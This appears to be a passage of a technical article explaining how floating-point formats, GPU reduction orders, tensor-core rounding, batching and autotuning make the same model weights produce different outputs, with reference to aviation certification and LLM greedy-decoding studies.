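# When the same model weights behave differently: accelerators, number formats and quantized copies

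## What is approved when a trained model is approved

During training, a computer adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The developers then freeze the weights, test the model and decide whether it is good enough to use. They often run these tests on the kind of machine used for training, then deploy the model on another kind, such as a flight computer, a phone or a rented server with another make of chip. The outputs may differ there even if the weights are unchanged. Whether the original test results still apply on the new machine matters as much for a small network that reads camera images as for a large language model.

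Xwing, a San Francisco company working on autonomous cargo aircraft, built a network that finds runways in camera images. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the network's path from the training servers towards the aircraft. The team trained it in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, on about 23,000 real and 5,000 synthetic images. For each image, the network outputs a box around the runway, the positions of the runway's corners and a confidence score. The software discards any detection that scores below 0.7. On a validation set of real images, the best version reached an average precision of 0.89 for the boxes and 0.99 for the corners.

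Aircraft computers have less memory than training servers and must answer by a deadline, so the engineers convert the network into an executable program with a tool such as NVIDIA's TensorRT. The conversion may merge layers, remove some weights or quantize the rest, which means storing them with fewer bits. Durand and colleagues warn that any of these changes can affect detection. They accept them because the conversion is deterministic and because they compute the final certification figures on the converted network. The second reason is more important, since a deterministic conversion could still lower accuracy in the same way every time. The PyTorch scores alone would not show this loss, because they measure the network before conversion.

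### What the file fixes and what the runtime supplies

A complete model file contains the model's operations, the order in which they feed one another, and the weights they use. The runtime is everything else needed to turn weights into outputs, including the libraries, compiler, settings and chip. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) describes how models are usually deployed, from the point of view of aircraft builders. A deployment framework reads the file and, while the model is running, assigns operations to accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that perform many multiplications at once. It may also quantize a matrix multiplication on the fly to suit the accelerator. This gives users speed and convenience but little information about what the framework did.

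Even the list of operations can be ambiguous. Many image networks contain a max-pooling layer, which slides a small window over a grid of numbers and keeps the largest number in each window. Where the window does not fit the grid, the software pads the edges. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that the library Keras adds padding only on the right and at the bottom, whereas PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides. For example, a layer might process the row 3, 9, 4, 1, 7 with a window two wide that moves two places at a time. With one padded place on the right, the windows cover (3, 9), (4, 1) and (7, padding), and the layer outputs 9, 4, 7. With one padded place at each end, they cover (padding, 3), (9, 4) and (1, 7), and the layer outputs 3, 9, 7. Pooling has no weights, so even a careful engineer could not detect this difference by comparing the two weight sets. An engineer who moves a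 model between the libraries has to add an explicit padding step to get the same function.

That kind of mismatch is a translation mistake and can be corrected, but rounding is harder to remove. Computers store most of a model's values as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant bits. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the significant bits determine how closely spaced the numbers are. Three formats matter most here.

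| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The count of significant bits includes a leading 1 that the formats do not store. FP16 and BF16 take the same space, but BF16 has the same range as FP32 with less precision. FP16 overflows above 65,504, but its neighbouring numbers are eight times closer together than those of BF16.

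These gaps are small, but they can change an output. Suppose that a runway detector with Xwing's cut-off of 0.7 computes a confidence of 0.7005. Between 0.5 and 1, FP16 numbers lie 1/2048 apart, so the confidence rounds to about 0.7007 and the detection is kept. BF16 numbers in that range lie 1/256 apart, so the confidence rounds to about 0.6992, and software that compares it with 0.7 at full precision rejects the detection. A real network rounds at every layer, not only at the end, and chips add up long sums in different orders, which also changes the rounding.

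The last layer of a classifier or language model computes a logit, or raw score, for each possible answer. An image classifier computes one logit per class and answers with the class that has the highest. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At step *t* it computes a logit *z*ₜ(*v*) for every token *v* in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next step. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest logit, *y*ₜ = argmaxᵥ *z*ₜ(*v*).

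Greedy decoding involves no random draw and can be deterministic within one fixed runtime, but its output can change with the number format or the machine. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six language models of 1.1 to 7 billion weights on identical hardware, once in BF16 and once in FP16. With the library's determinism settings on, repeated runs in either format were identical in every bit, but 49 to 100 percent of prompts produced different text between the two formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding in each format across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of inputs processed together). FP32 came close to perfect reproducibility, FP16 varied moderately and BF16 was substantially unstable.

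### Why safety-critical software is tested as compiled code

Developers of conventional aircraft software have long dealt with a similar gap. Programmers write source code, but a processor executes only the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it, and these do not always match the source line by line. For instance, a compiler may insert a check that an array index is within bounds, which creates a branch that no programmer wrote. Morton uses this example in *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* to explain why the most critical class of airborne software needs extra verification of code that the compiler adds. (DO-178C is the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software.) A different compiler version or optimization setting can also produce different instructions from the same source, and a different processor can execute them with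 different timing. Tests on a desktop computer would not examine any of this, so developers test the compiled program on its target, the exact hardware and software it will run on in service.

The approval covers that compiled program too, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts the executable code as part of the approved design. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), inspectors confirm that the right build came from the controlled library, that staff followed the approved loading instructions, and that the version numbers and data integrity checks are correct in the unit itself.

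If the compiler or processor later changes, the evidence must be re-examined, but it is not automatically void. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) told applicants to analyse changes in processor, compiler version, compiler options and optimization. It also let them reuse previously approved material on a new project if, among other conditions, the target computer was the same and the environments were either the same or shown to give identical results. The FAA deleted the chapters containing these provisions in 2018, having moved some of their topics into advisory circulars and dropped others. One of the circulars, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), still recommends that new tool versions, the development environment and the processor be covered by a change impact analysis, which identifies what a change could affect and which checks the developer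 must repeat. That circular is only advice. Its companion, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), is also optional, but a developer who chooses that route must carry out both the analysis and any verification it shows to be necessary.

Neural networks fit this pattern fairly well. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes a development process for avionics in which engineers freeze the model, optimize and convert it for the host platform, generate binary code and load that code on the target. The frozen model is roughly equivalent to source code in an ordinary project, because it still goes through several transformations before it runs on the aircraft.

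### Three meanings of "the same model"

When an engineer says that the model on the device is the same as the reference model, the version the team evaluated, they may mean that it has the same file, the same outputs or the same behaviour. Each of these claims has its own test, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

The file is the easiest to check. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit or corruption changes it. Durand and colleagues use hashes to protect their images and labels, and hashes work equally well for weights. But a matching hash doesn't check the runtime. Du and colleagues describe how model hubs ordinarily distribute one checkpoint, a saved file of weights, which serving software casts to BF16 or FP16 when loading it. Two servers can therefore hold files with identical hashes and still produce different text. With TinyLlama,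 a model of 1.1 billion weights, the two formats gave different text on 59 to 70 percent of prompts, depending on the benchmark. Hashes can also raise false alarms, since changing a date in the file's header changes the hash but not the weights.

Bit-identical output is a much stronger property, because if the device and the reference model return exactly the same digits for an input, any score computed from that output is also the same. The draft aviation standard ARP 6983 aimed for this exact reproduction when Gauffriau and colleagues wrote about it in 2023. But an exact copy also reproduces the original's failures. Xwing's runway detector was allowed to fail in one approach out of 10,000. To show what engineers should do about a shortfall, Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped their estimation procedure early, when it put the failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³, about 58 times the limit.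 A bit-identical copy of that detector would pass any comparison with the original and miss the safety requirement by the same factor. It could do worse than the original on a slow computer, because correct runway corners are of little use if they arrive late.

Another standard is behaviour within stated limits. The developer chooses a set of inputs, a measure and a tolerance, and accepts the device's version if it stays within that tolerance. For a runway detector, the limit might be the number of pixels by which the corners may move. For a language model, it might be the share of answers allowed to flip between right and wrong. A model that falls far short of the bit-identical test can still pass this one easily. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a computer grades by running the submitted code, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the same text in both formats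 for only 26.2 percent of problems, but the pass-or-fail result agreed on 97.6 percent. That agreement is informative because the model solves about half of the problems; a model that failed nearly all of them in both formats would also show high agreement.

Whether the change of format is acceptable then depends on which limits the developer states. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same Qwen model flipped on 19 percent of prompts between the same two formats. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the change would pass on the programming problems and fail on the mathematics problems.

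### What "approved" means for a language model

Developers and outside testers evaluate general-purpose language models for ability and safety and publish the results. No authority certifies these models the way aviation authorities certify software, by approving a particular executable on a particular processor before the public can use it. For these models, "approved" can therefore mean only "covered by published evaluations".

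Every evaluation of a model uses a particular number format, particular library versions and a particular chip. People who later serve the model may choose a different runtime, or may not choose one at all. Du and colleagues note that a library default or a configuration flag can determine whether one copy of a model runs in BF16 and another in FP16. Two evaluations in different runtimes can report similar accuracy while disagreeing on individual questions, because answers that flip from right to wrong offset answers that flip from wrong to right. A published score is direct evidence only about the runtime that produced it, and its value as evidence about another runtime depends on how well someone has compared the two.

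## Why the same weights produce different numbers on different chips

A computer rounds the result of every floating-point addition to a number that the format can hold, so the total of three or more numbers can depend on the order in which it adds them. Suppose a machine that rounds correctly to three significant decimal digits has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from the left, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

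In the number formats used for neural networks, the way additions are grouped can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an FP16 example with 65,504, −65,504 and 1. If the two large numbers are added first, they cancel and the total is 1. If 1 and −65,504 are added first, the result should be −65,503, but FP16 cannot represent that number and rounds it to −65,504, so the total is 0. Swapping the two numbers within a single addition does not change the result. Engineers call the grouping of a whole sum its reduction order.

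Most of the computation in a neural network consists of long sums. In a matrix multiplication, each output is a dot product, which the computer calculates by multiplying *K* inputs by *K* weights and adding up the products. In a language model with 8 billion weights, a typical layer has a *K* of 4,096, so the additions can be grouped in a great many ways.

### How large the error can be

*CertiSum* (2026) sets out the usual model of rounding, fl(*a* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*)(1 + *δ*), with |*δ*| ≤ *u*. Here fl(*a* + *b*) is the number the computer returns and *δ* is the relative error of that one addition. The unit roundoff *u* is the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in FP32. Multiplication follows the same rule. Each product in a dot product picks up one rounding error when the computer forms it and at most *K* − 1 more as it passes through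 the additions. Combining these errors gives the standard worst-case bound:

|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ [*Ku* / (1 − *Ku*)] × Σₖ |*a*ₖ*b*ₖ|

Here *s* is the exact dot product, *ŝ* is the computed one, *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the *k*-th input and weight, and Σₖ adds the absolute values of all *K* products. The bound holds only if *Ku* is less than 1 and no number overflows or underflows. For *K* = 4,096 in FP32, the factor in square brackets is about 0.00024. If a chip kept its running total in BF16, *Ku* would be 16 and the bound would not apply. This is one reason accelerators usually multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products at or near FP32 precision.

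The bound holds for every reduction order, so it limits how far apart two chips' results can be, but it doesn't predict either result. Some orders have a much tighter bound. If the computer adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each of the 4,096 products passes through only 12 additions, so 13 replaces *K* and the factor falls below one millionth. The relative error can still be large when positive and negative products nearly cancel, because *s* is then small while the sum of sizes is not. In the FP16 example above, the error was as large as the answer.

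### Choices that differ between machines

A machine that always uses the same reduction order returns the same bits in every run, but two such machines can return different bits if their orders differ. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit on several kinds of hardware, points out that the "deterministic mode" of most machine-learning frameworks guarantees the same results only for repeated runs on one machine in one environment.

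Even ordinary processors differ in how they group the numbers in a sum. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs how the numerical library NumPy adds up an array on an Apple M3 Max. NumPy works through blocks of 128 numbers, keeping eight running totals in each block and then combining them. GPUs use more levels of grouping. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that each thread first adds the values it holds, then a group of threads combines its totals, and finally the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads can change the grouping at each level.

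To multiply matrices, a GPU program divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the chip's processors, which computes the tile's dot products one block of *K* at a time. Tile size does not necessarily affect any individual sum, but it can affect which matrix instruction the processor uses and how many products that instruction adds at once.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested which of these choices matter. They took a kernel designed to return identical bits on three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100), gave every GPU the same inputs, and relaxed one of the kernel's constraints at a time. The tests used ordinary FP32 arithmetic unless the experiment changed it. For layers processing 32 inputs at once, 72 combinations of tile size and other settings produced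 only four distinct outputs. Tile height and width had no effect on the bits. The important setting was how many pieces the program split each sum into along *K*.

Programs split sums into pieces because a small batch produces too few tiles to keep every processor busy. On five of the six layers that Cooper and colleagues tested at this batch size, splitting made the multiplication 1.9 to 5.6 times faster. But using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pieces gave five different outputs on every layer. A common rule sets the number of pieces based on the number of processors on the chip. For one layer, this rule gave 2 pieces on the A100 (108 processors), 8 on the L40S (142) and 16 on the H100 (114). With this rule, the three GPUs' outputs did not all match on four of the six layers.

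Most developers leave such decisions to a library. NVIDIA's cuBLAS is closed-source and selects a kernel based on the chip and the dimensions of the matrices. Cooper and colleagues used it to run seven FP32 multiplications on three GPUs. The A100 and L40S gave different bits on all seven. The H100 matched the A100 on three and the L40S on two, apparently because cuBLAS happened to select the same kernel for each matching pair. Wherever two GPUs gave different results, 88 to 99 percent of the output numbers differed, but the largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale.

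Another difference comes from fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third with one rounding. Separate instructions round twice. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The fused instruction keeps 1.0201 until after the subtraction and returns 0.0001. A compiler often decides whether to fuse, so the same source code can give either answer.

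A program can also lose precision before it adds anything. In TF32 mode, NVIDIA's matrix units accept FP32 numbers but keep only 11 of their 24 significant bits. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, TF32 took 42 percent of the time of ordinary FP32 arithmetic on the typical small-batch layer, but the worst error was about 160 times larger. Programmers can easily turn TF32 on by accident. The team had disabled it in PyTorch, but that switch does not affect kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. When they left the precision setting out of their Triton kernel, all nine test multiplications returned exactly the TF32 result on all three GPUs.

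### Choices that differ between runs on one machine

Several of these choices can also change from one run to the next. When processors work on pieces of the same sum, the program is often fastest if each one adds its piece to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The reduction order then depends on which processor finishes first. Cooper and colleagues ran this version 50 times for each combination of six layers and three GPUs, and in 15 of the 18 cases they got 50 different results. The other three cases all involved the same very wide layer, where the processors happened to finish in a stable order. When the program instead stored the pieces and added them in a fixed order, every run gave the same result, and the program was slightly faster.

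Automatic tuning is a less obvious source of chance variation. An autotuner runs several versions of a kernel on the local chip, times them and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues used the same list of candidates on three GPUs, the autotuner selected the same version on all three for only three of nine multiplications. Repeating the search on the A100 changed the selection for one of the nine, because two versions were almost equally fast. The tuned kernels still produced identical bits on all three GPUs for seven of the nine multiplications. However, the autotuner compares only speed, and when Cooper and colleagues included TF32 as an option, it selected TF32 in 26 of 27 cases.

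On a shared server, one user's result can depend on how many other users are sending requests. The server processes their inputs as a batch, and the library may choose a different kernel for a larger batch. Cooper and colleagues compared the output for one input processed alone with its output in batches of up to 64. With cuBLAS, the output differed at eleven of the twelve batch sizes they tried, on every layer and every GPU. Each kernel may be repeatable, but users can't control the batch size. Some developers therefore write batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of operations the same for every batch size.

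Yang and colleagues note that when a program comes without finished machine code for a chip, the graphics driver produces that code as the program loads. A routine driver update can therefore also change the bits of the result, even when the weights, program and chip stay the same.

### The arithmetic inside matrix units

Fixing every software choice would still not make all GPUs produce the same numbers. Since 2017, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have contained tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of two matrices in a single instruction. AMD calls its equivalent matrix cores. These cores add several products in one step, and the vendors do not document the rounding. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that no standard specifies the result of these instructions. They needed nine different algorithms to reproduce the matrix instructions of ten GPU architectures,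 eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD.

Researchers work out how the units do arithmetic by feeding them chosen numbers. To find how many binary places a unit keeps, Badash and colleagues gave it the products 1, −1 and a small power of two, then made the small product smaller until it disappeared from the total. On Ampere, the A100's architecture, the smallest product that still appeared was 2⁻²⁴. To find the order of addition, they set a group of products to large numbers that cancelled and checked whether the total was the same as when the group was zero. If it was, the unit had added that group together before adding the rest. Ampere adds the running total and eight products in one step, then adds the next eight. Hopper, the H100's architecture, adds the running total and all sixteen products at once and keeps one more binary place. Both cut off the bits that do not fit instead of rounding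 to the nearest number.

Badash and colleagues used these findings to write a program that reproduces the GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and also on multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. An auditor who knows which GPU a company used could therefore check its matrix multiplications without owning that GPU. The team has not yet built the method into a complete model, which would also require reproducing the exact behaviour of other operations, such as attention.

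*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) examined eleven NVIDIA GPUs in this way, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) extended the work to three generations of AMD chips. The table gives their findings for FP16 inputs and FP32 results.

| GPU | Products added per step | Binary places kept while adding | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
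| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | cuts off |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | cuts off |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | cuts off |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | to nearest |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 4, in pairs | rounds to FP32 after each addition | to nearest |
| AMD MI300 | 8 | 24 | to nearest |

One binary place can decide whether a small number counts at all. Take the sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The unit lines up all four numbers with the largest, which lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. With 24 places, the last bit it keeps is worth 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195, so both small numbers disappear and the total is 0. With 25 places, the last bit is worth about 0.00098. Each 0.001 then leaves one such bit behind, and the total is about 0.00195. By this arithmetic an A100 returns 0 and an H100 returns 0.00195. (Badash and colleagues print the same sum with 0 for an L40S and 0.0020 for an A100, but this conflicts with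 their own finding that those two architectures add in the same way.)

The result of a sum can depend on which factors produced a term, even when the term's value is the same. Khattak and Mikaitis used a V100 to add 2.25 and two copies of 2⁻²³. The small numbers contributed to the result when the 2.25 was computed as 1.5 × 1.5, but were lost when it was computed as 1 × 2.25, because the unit stored the two products in slightly different forms.

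AMD's three designs differ from one another as much as they differ from NVIDIA's. The MI100 adds each group of products exactly and rounds once, while its successor rounds after every addition and treats extremely small numbers as zero. The MI300 sometimes rounds down, towards the more negative number, before its final rounding. In one test by Khattak and colleagues, two positive numbers added up to exactly 1, but the same numbers with minus signs added up to about −1.00000012.

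These details affect accuracy as well as agreement. Khattak and colleagues used software models of the chips to test a method that builds high-precision multiplications out of FP16 or BF16 pieces. NVIDIA's B200 consistently had a larger error than the AMD chips, and its error grew with the length of the sums. They attribute this to the B200 cutting off bits where the AMD chips round to the nearest number.

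The same chip can round a calculation differently depending on which instruction it runs. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one H100 instruction for 8-bit floating-point numbers keeps only 13 binary places while adding, but another converts the same inputs to FP16 first and keeps 25. The library chooses between these instructions, so the rounding can change even if the user keeps the same GPU.

Experiments by Cooper and colleagues help separate the effect of the circuits from that of the software. With cuBLAS choosing the kernels, the A100 and L40S disagreed on all seven multiplications. When every GPU ran the same TF32 kernel, those two agreed on all nine, and the H100 disagreed with both on all nine. The choice of kernels therefore probably caused the disagreements with cuBLAS, and the H100's matrix unit probably caused its disagreement in TF32. A program can avoid the matrix units by using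 a GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits, whose fused multiply-add follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point numbers. With those circuits and a fixed order of operations, Cooper and colleagues obtained identical bits on all three GPUs. Khattak and colleagues' conclusion that software control cannot make small matrix multiplications reproducible across these devices is therefore true only of the matrix units.

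The reliability of a model of a matrix unit depends on how well it has been tested. Testing every input is impossible, because even sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations. For the MI300, hand-designed tests missed a rounding step that random testing later revealed, when about one trial in a million produced a mismatch between the model and the chip. After correcting the model, Khattak and colleagues ran ten million trials for each 16-bit format and found no mismatches. They calculate, with near certainty, that fewer than about 1.4 in a million inputs drawn in the same way would give a wrong bit. Inputs from a real network may be distributed differently, so this bound may not apply to them.

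### One network on 75 platforms

Most of these studies examine single multiplications. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, had already measured the effect on a complete network's output. They ran trained image classifiers on 75 platforms from Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and their own laboratory, each defined by its processor design, number of cores and amount of memory. The trained model, the input images and the version of TensorFlow, the software library, were the same on every platform. For one model and one input, the platforms produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities.

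Each of the 64 platforms that ran the networks on ordinary processors (CPUs) returned the same output every time, but together they produced 3 to 16 different outputs, depending on the model. To find the cause, Schlögl and colleagues compared nine Intel and AMD designs, all with two cores, and found five different outputs. Designs with the same output had the same level of support for SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Wider instructions let the processor keep more running totals, which changes the order in which it adds the numbers.

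Adding cores removed some of these differences. With 16 cores, the nine designs produced only three different outputs, because each core's share of the work was too small for the widest instructions. So renting a larger machine with the same type of processor can change a model's output.

The 11 GPU platforms were less predictable. They produced 8 to 10 different outputs per model, no two GPUs ever produced the same one, and 39 of the 99 outputs varied between runs. Schlögl and colleagues traced this to convolution, the operation in which an image network slides a small grid of weights over its input. GPU libraries contain several algorithms for convolution, some of which transform the numbers first and so round them differently. Before processing the first image, TensorFlow timed each algorithm once for every layer and kept the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change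 the choice. In 33 runs of the same network on the same data, one P100 GPU used six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs.

TensorFlow has a setting that picks the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. This can stop outputs from varying between runs on one GPU, but it can't stop all the variation between GPUs, because they don't all support the same algorithms. When Schlögl and colleagues controlled for the causes they had found, all outputs were repeatable, so they ruled out races between processors in their experiments. Cooper and colleagues did find such races in 2026, but in language-model kernels that split their sums.

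On a set of CPU platforms, one network produced nine different outputs in FP32 but only three in FP16 and four in a 64-bit format. Coarse rounding in FP16 can turn two slightly different numbers into the same number. But where FP16 outputs did differ, they differed by more, so having fewer distinct outputs does not make FP16 the safer format for a language model.

In a classifier with 18 main layers, the differences between platforms grew at some steps and shrank at others. The first convolution gave different numbers on different platforms. Later convolutions usually increased the number of distinct results, though one reduced it. The activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, brought the results closer together each time. The final probabilities still differed between platforms, but on natural images the most likely class was rarely different.

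## How small numerical differences become different answers

A rounding difference changes a model's answer only if it changes which option has the highest logit, and that depends on how far ahead the leading option was.

### How large a lead is safe

Suppose that moving a model to another machine changes every logit by at most *d*. In the worst case, the highest logit falls by *d* and the second-highest rises by *d*, which shrinks the gap between them by 2*d*. If the original gap is larger than 2*d*, no other logit can overtake the highest. With logits of 18.0 and 17.5 and a *d* of 0.2, the first ends no lower than 17.8 and the second no higher than 17.7. With a *d* of 0.3, their order could reverse. A detector that compares one score with a fixed cut-off needs a margin of only *d*, because the cut-off does not move.

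A choice can also survive with a smaller lead. If every logit rises by the same amount, for instance, the order stays the same. Du and colleagues prove the exact condition. Let *v*₁ be the leading token, *z*(*v*) the logit of token *v*, and Δ*z*(*v*) the change in that logit. If neither set of logits has a tie for first place, the choice changes if and only if some other token *v* satisfies

Δ*z*(*v*) − Δ*z*(*v*₁) > *z*(*v*₁) − *z*(*v*)

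To overtake the leading token, another token must gain more on it than it was behind. No token can gain more than 2*d* on another, so a lead of 2*d* or more cannot be overtaken.

Du and colleagues measured both sides of this inequality for TinyLlama in BF16 and FP16. A logit typically changed by about 0.026 between the formats, so the gap between two tokens' logits typically changed by about 0.037. The two formats produced different text on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the step where the texts diverged. At comparable steps in the problems where the texts agreed, the top token's median lead over the second was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated inside the network was no larger in the problems where the texts diverged, so the smaller leads explain the divergence.

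Exact ties are common in BF16 because its numbers are widely spaced. Between 16 and 32 they are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range are either equal or differ by at least 0.125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one such step apparently decided which token ranked first. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so the logit of "know" was higher in the first run by ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. The three other tokens listed kept almost the same probability ratios to "have" in both runs, which suggests that only the logit of "know" changed.

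### What happens near a tie

Software converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If only two tokens are plausible, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the leading token's probability *q* by about *q*(1 − *q*) times that amount. A change of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1 points.

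In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times, in batches with other prompts, on four models of 8 to 12 billion weights. Logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. The variation was almost the same on three NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910.

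A near-tie between two tokens doesn't let us predict which one another machine will choose. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside Llama-3.1-8B, running in FP32. Rounding erased most of the changes, leaving the last layer's output identical in every bit, but a few grew from layer to layer and made the output jump suddenly. On ordinary prompts, these jumps hardly affected the top token's lead over the runner-up, which averaged more than 0.5.

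The team then adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied, and tested a grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸ in either of two directions. Neighbouring points on the grid gave different tokens 15 to 16 percent of the time, and the grid broke up into about 800 separate regions. An engineer can therefore use the 2*d* rule to find the choices at risk, but can't predict their outcomes without running the model on the new machine.

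### One decision or thousands

Rounding can change an image classifier's answer only if the image lies near the boundary between two classes, and a changed answer does not affect the next image. A language model, however, uses each token it chooses as input for the next choice. Once two runs choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts. Their logits can then differ by far more than rounding alone would cause, so later choices can change even where the top token has a large lead.

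Greedy decoding does not prevent this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt by itself through Qwen3-8B, then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Four of the outputs matched, but the one from the batch of 8 diverged from them at token 58. One prompt is not enough to tell how often this happens, but in this test the larger batches did not change the output more than the small one did.

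The two texts can also end at different points. In Du and colleagues' test, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs had different lengths. The average difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236, although no output could exceed 256 tokens.

Two runs are more likely to diverge in a longer text. If each token has an independent chance *p* of changing when the text before it is the same, the runs still agree after *n* tokens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows.

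| Chance of a change per token | Still identical after 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At 1 in 10,000, a tester who compares short answers would see almost no differences, yet nearly two-thirds of 10,000-token texts would differ somewhere.

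Measured rates can be much higher. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) generated text on one installation and computed which token another would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text and the same random numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99 percent of tokens matched across the GPU types, numbers of GPUs and software libraries they tried. If 1 token in 100 changes, half of all texts will have changed after 69 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues drew tokens at random rather than always taking the most likely one, so the rate under greedy decoding may differ.

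The formula is only a rough guide because *p* varies from token to token. At most tokens, the top choice has a large lead and almost no chance of changing, so a short answer with one close decision can be less stable than a long answer with none. Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times as common among changed tokens as among tokens in general, which matters when the answer is a number.

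### The same questions in twelve settings

Yuan and colleagues, whose study also appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how much these changes affect test scores. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using greedy decoding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reasoning models that write out long working before they answer, could use up to 32,768 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answer more directly, could use up to 2,048.

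Each model answered the same questions in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two numbers of GPUs (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The team repeated the experiment in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The questions included AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three sets of programming problems. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 settings.

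| Model | AIME'24 accuracy, in points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | AIME'24 answer length, in tokens (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | MATH500 accuracy, in points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 |
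| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |

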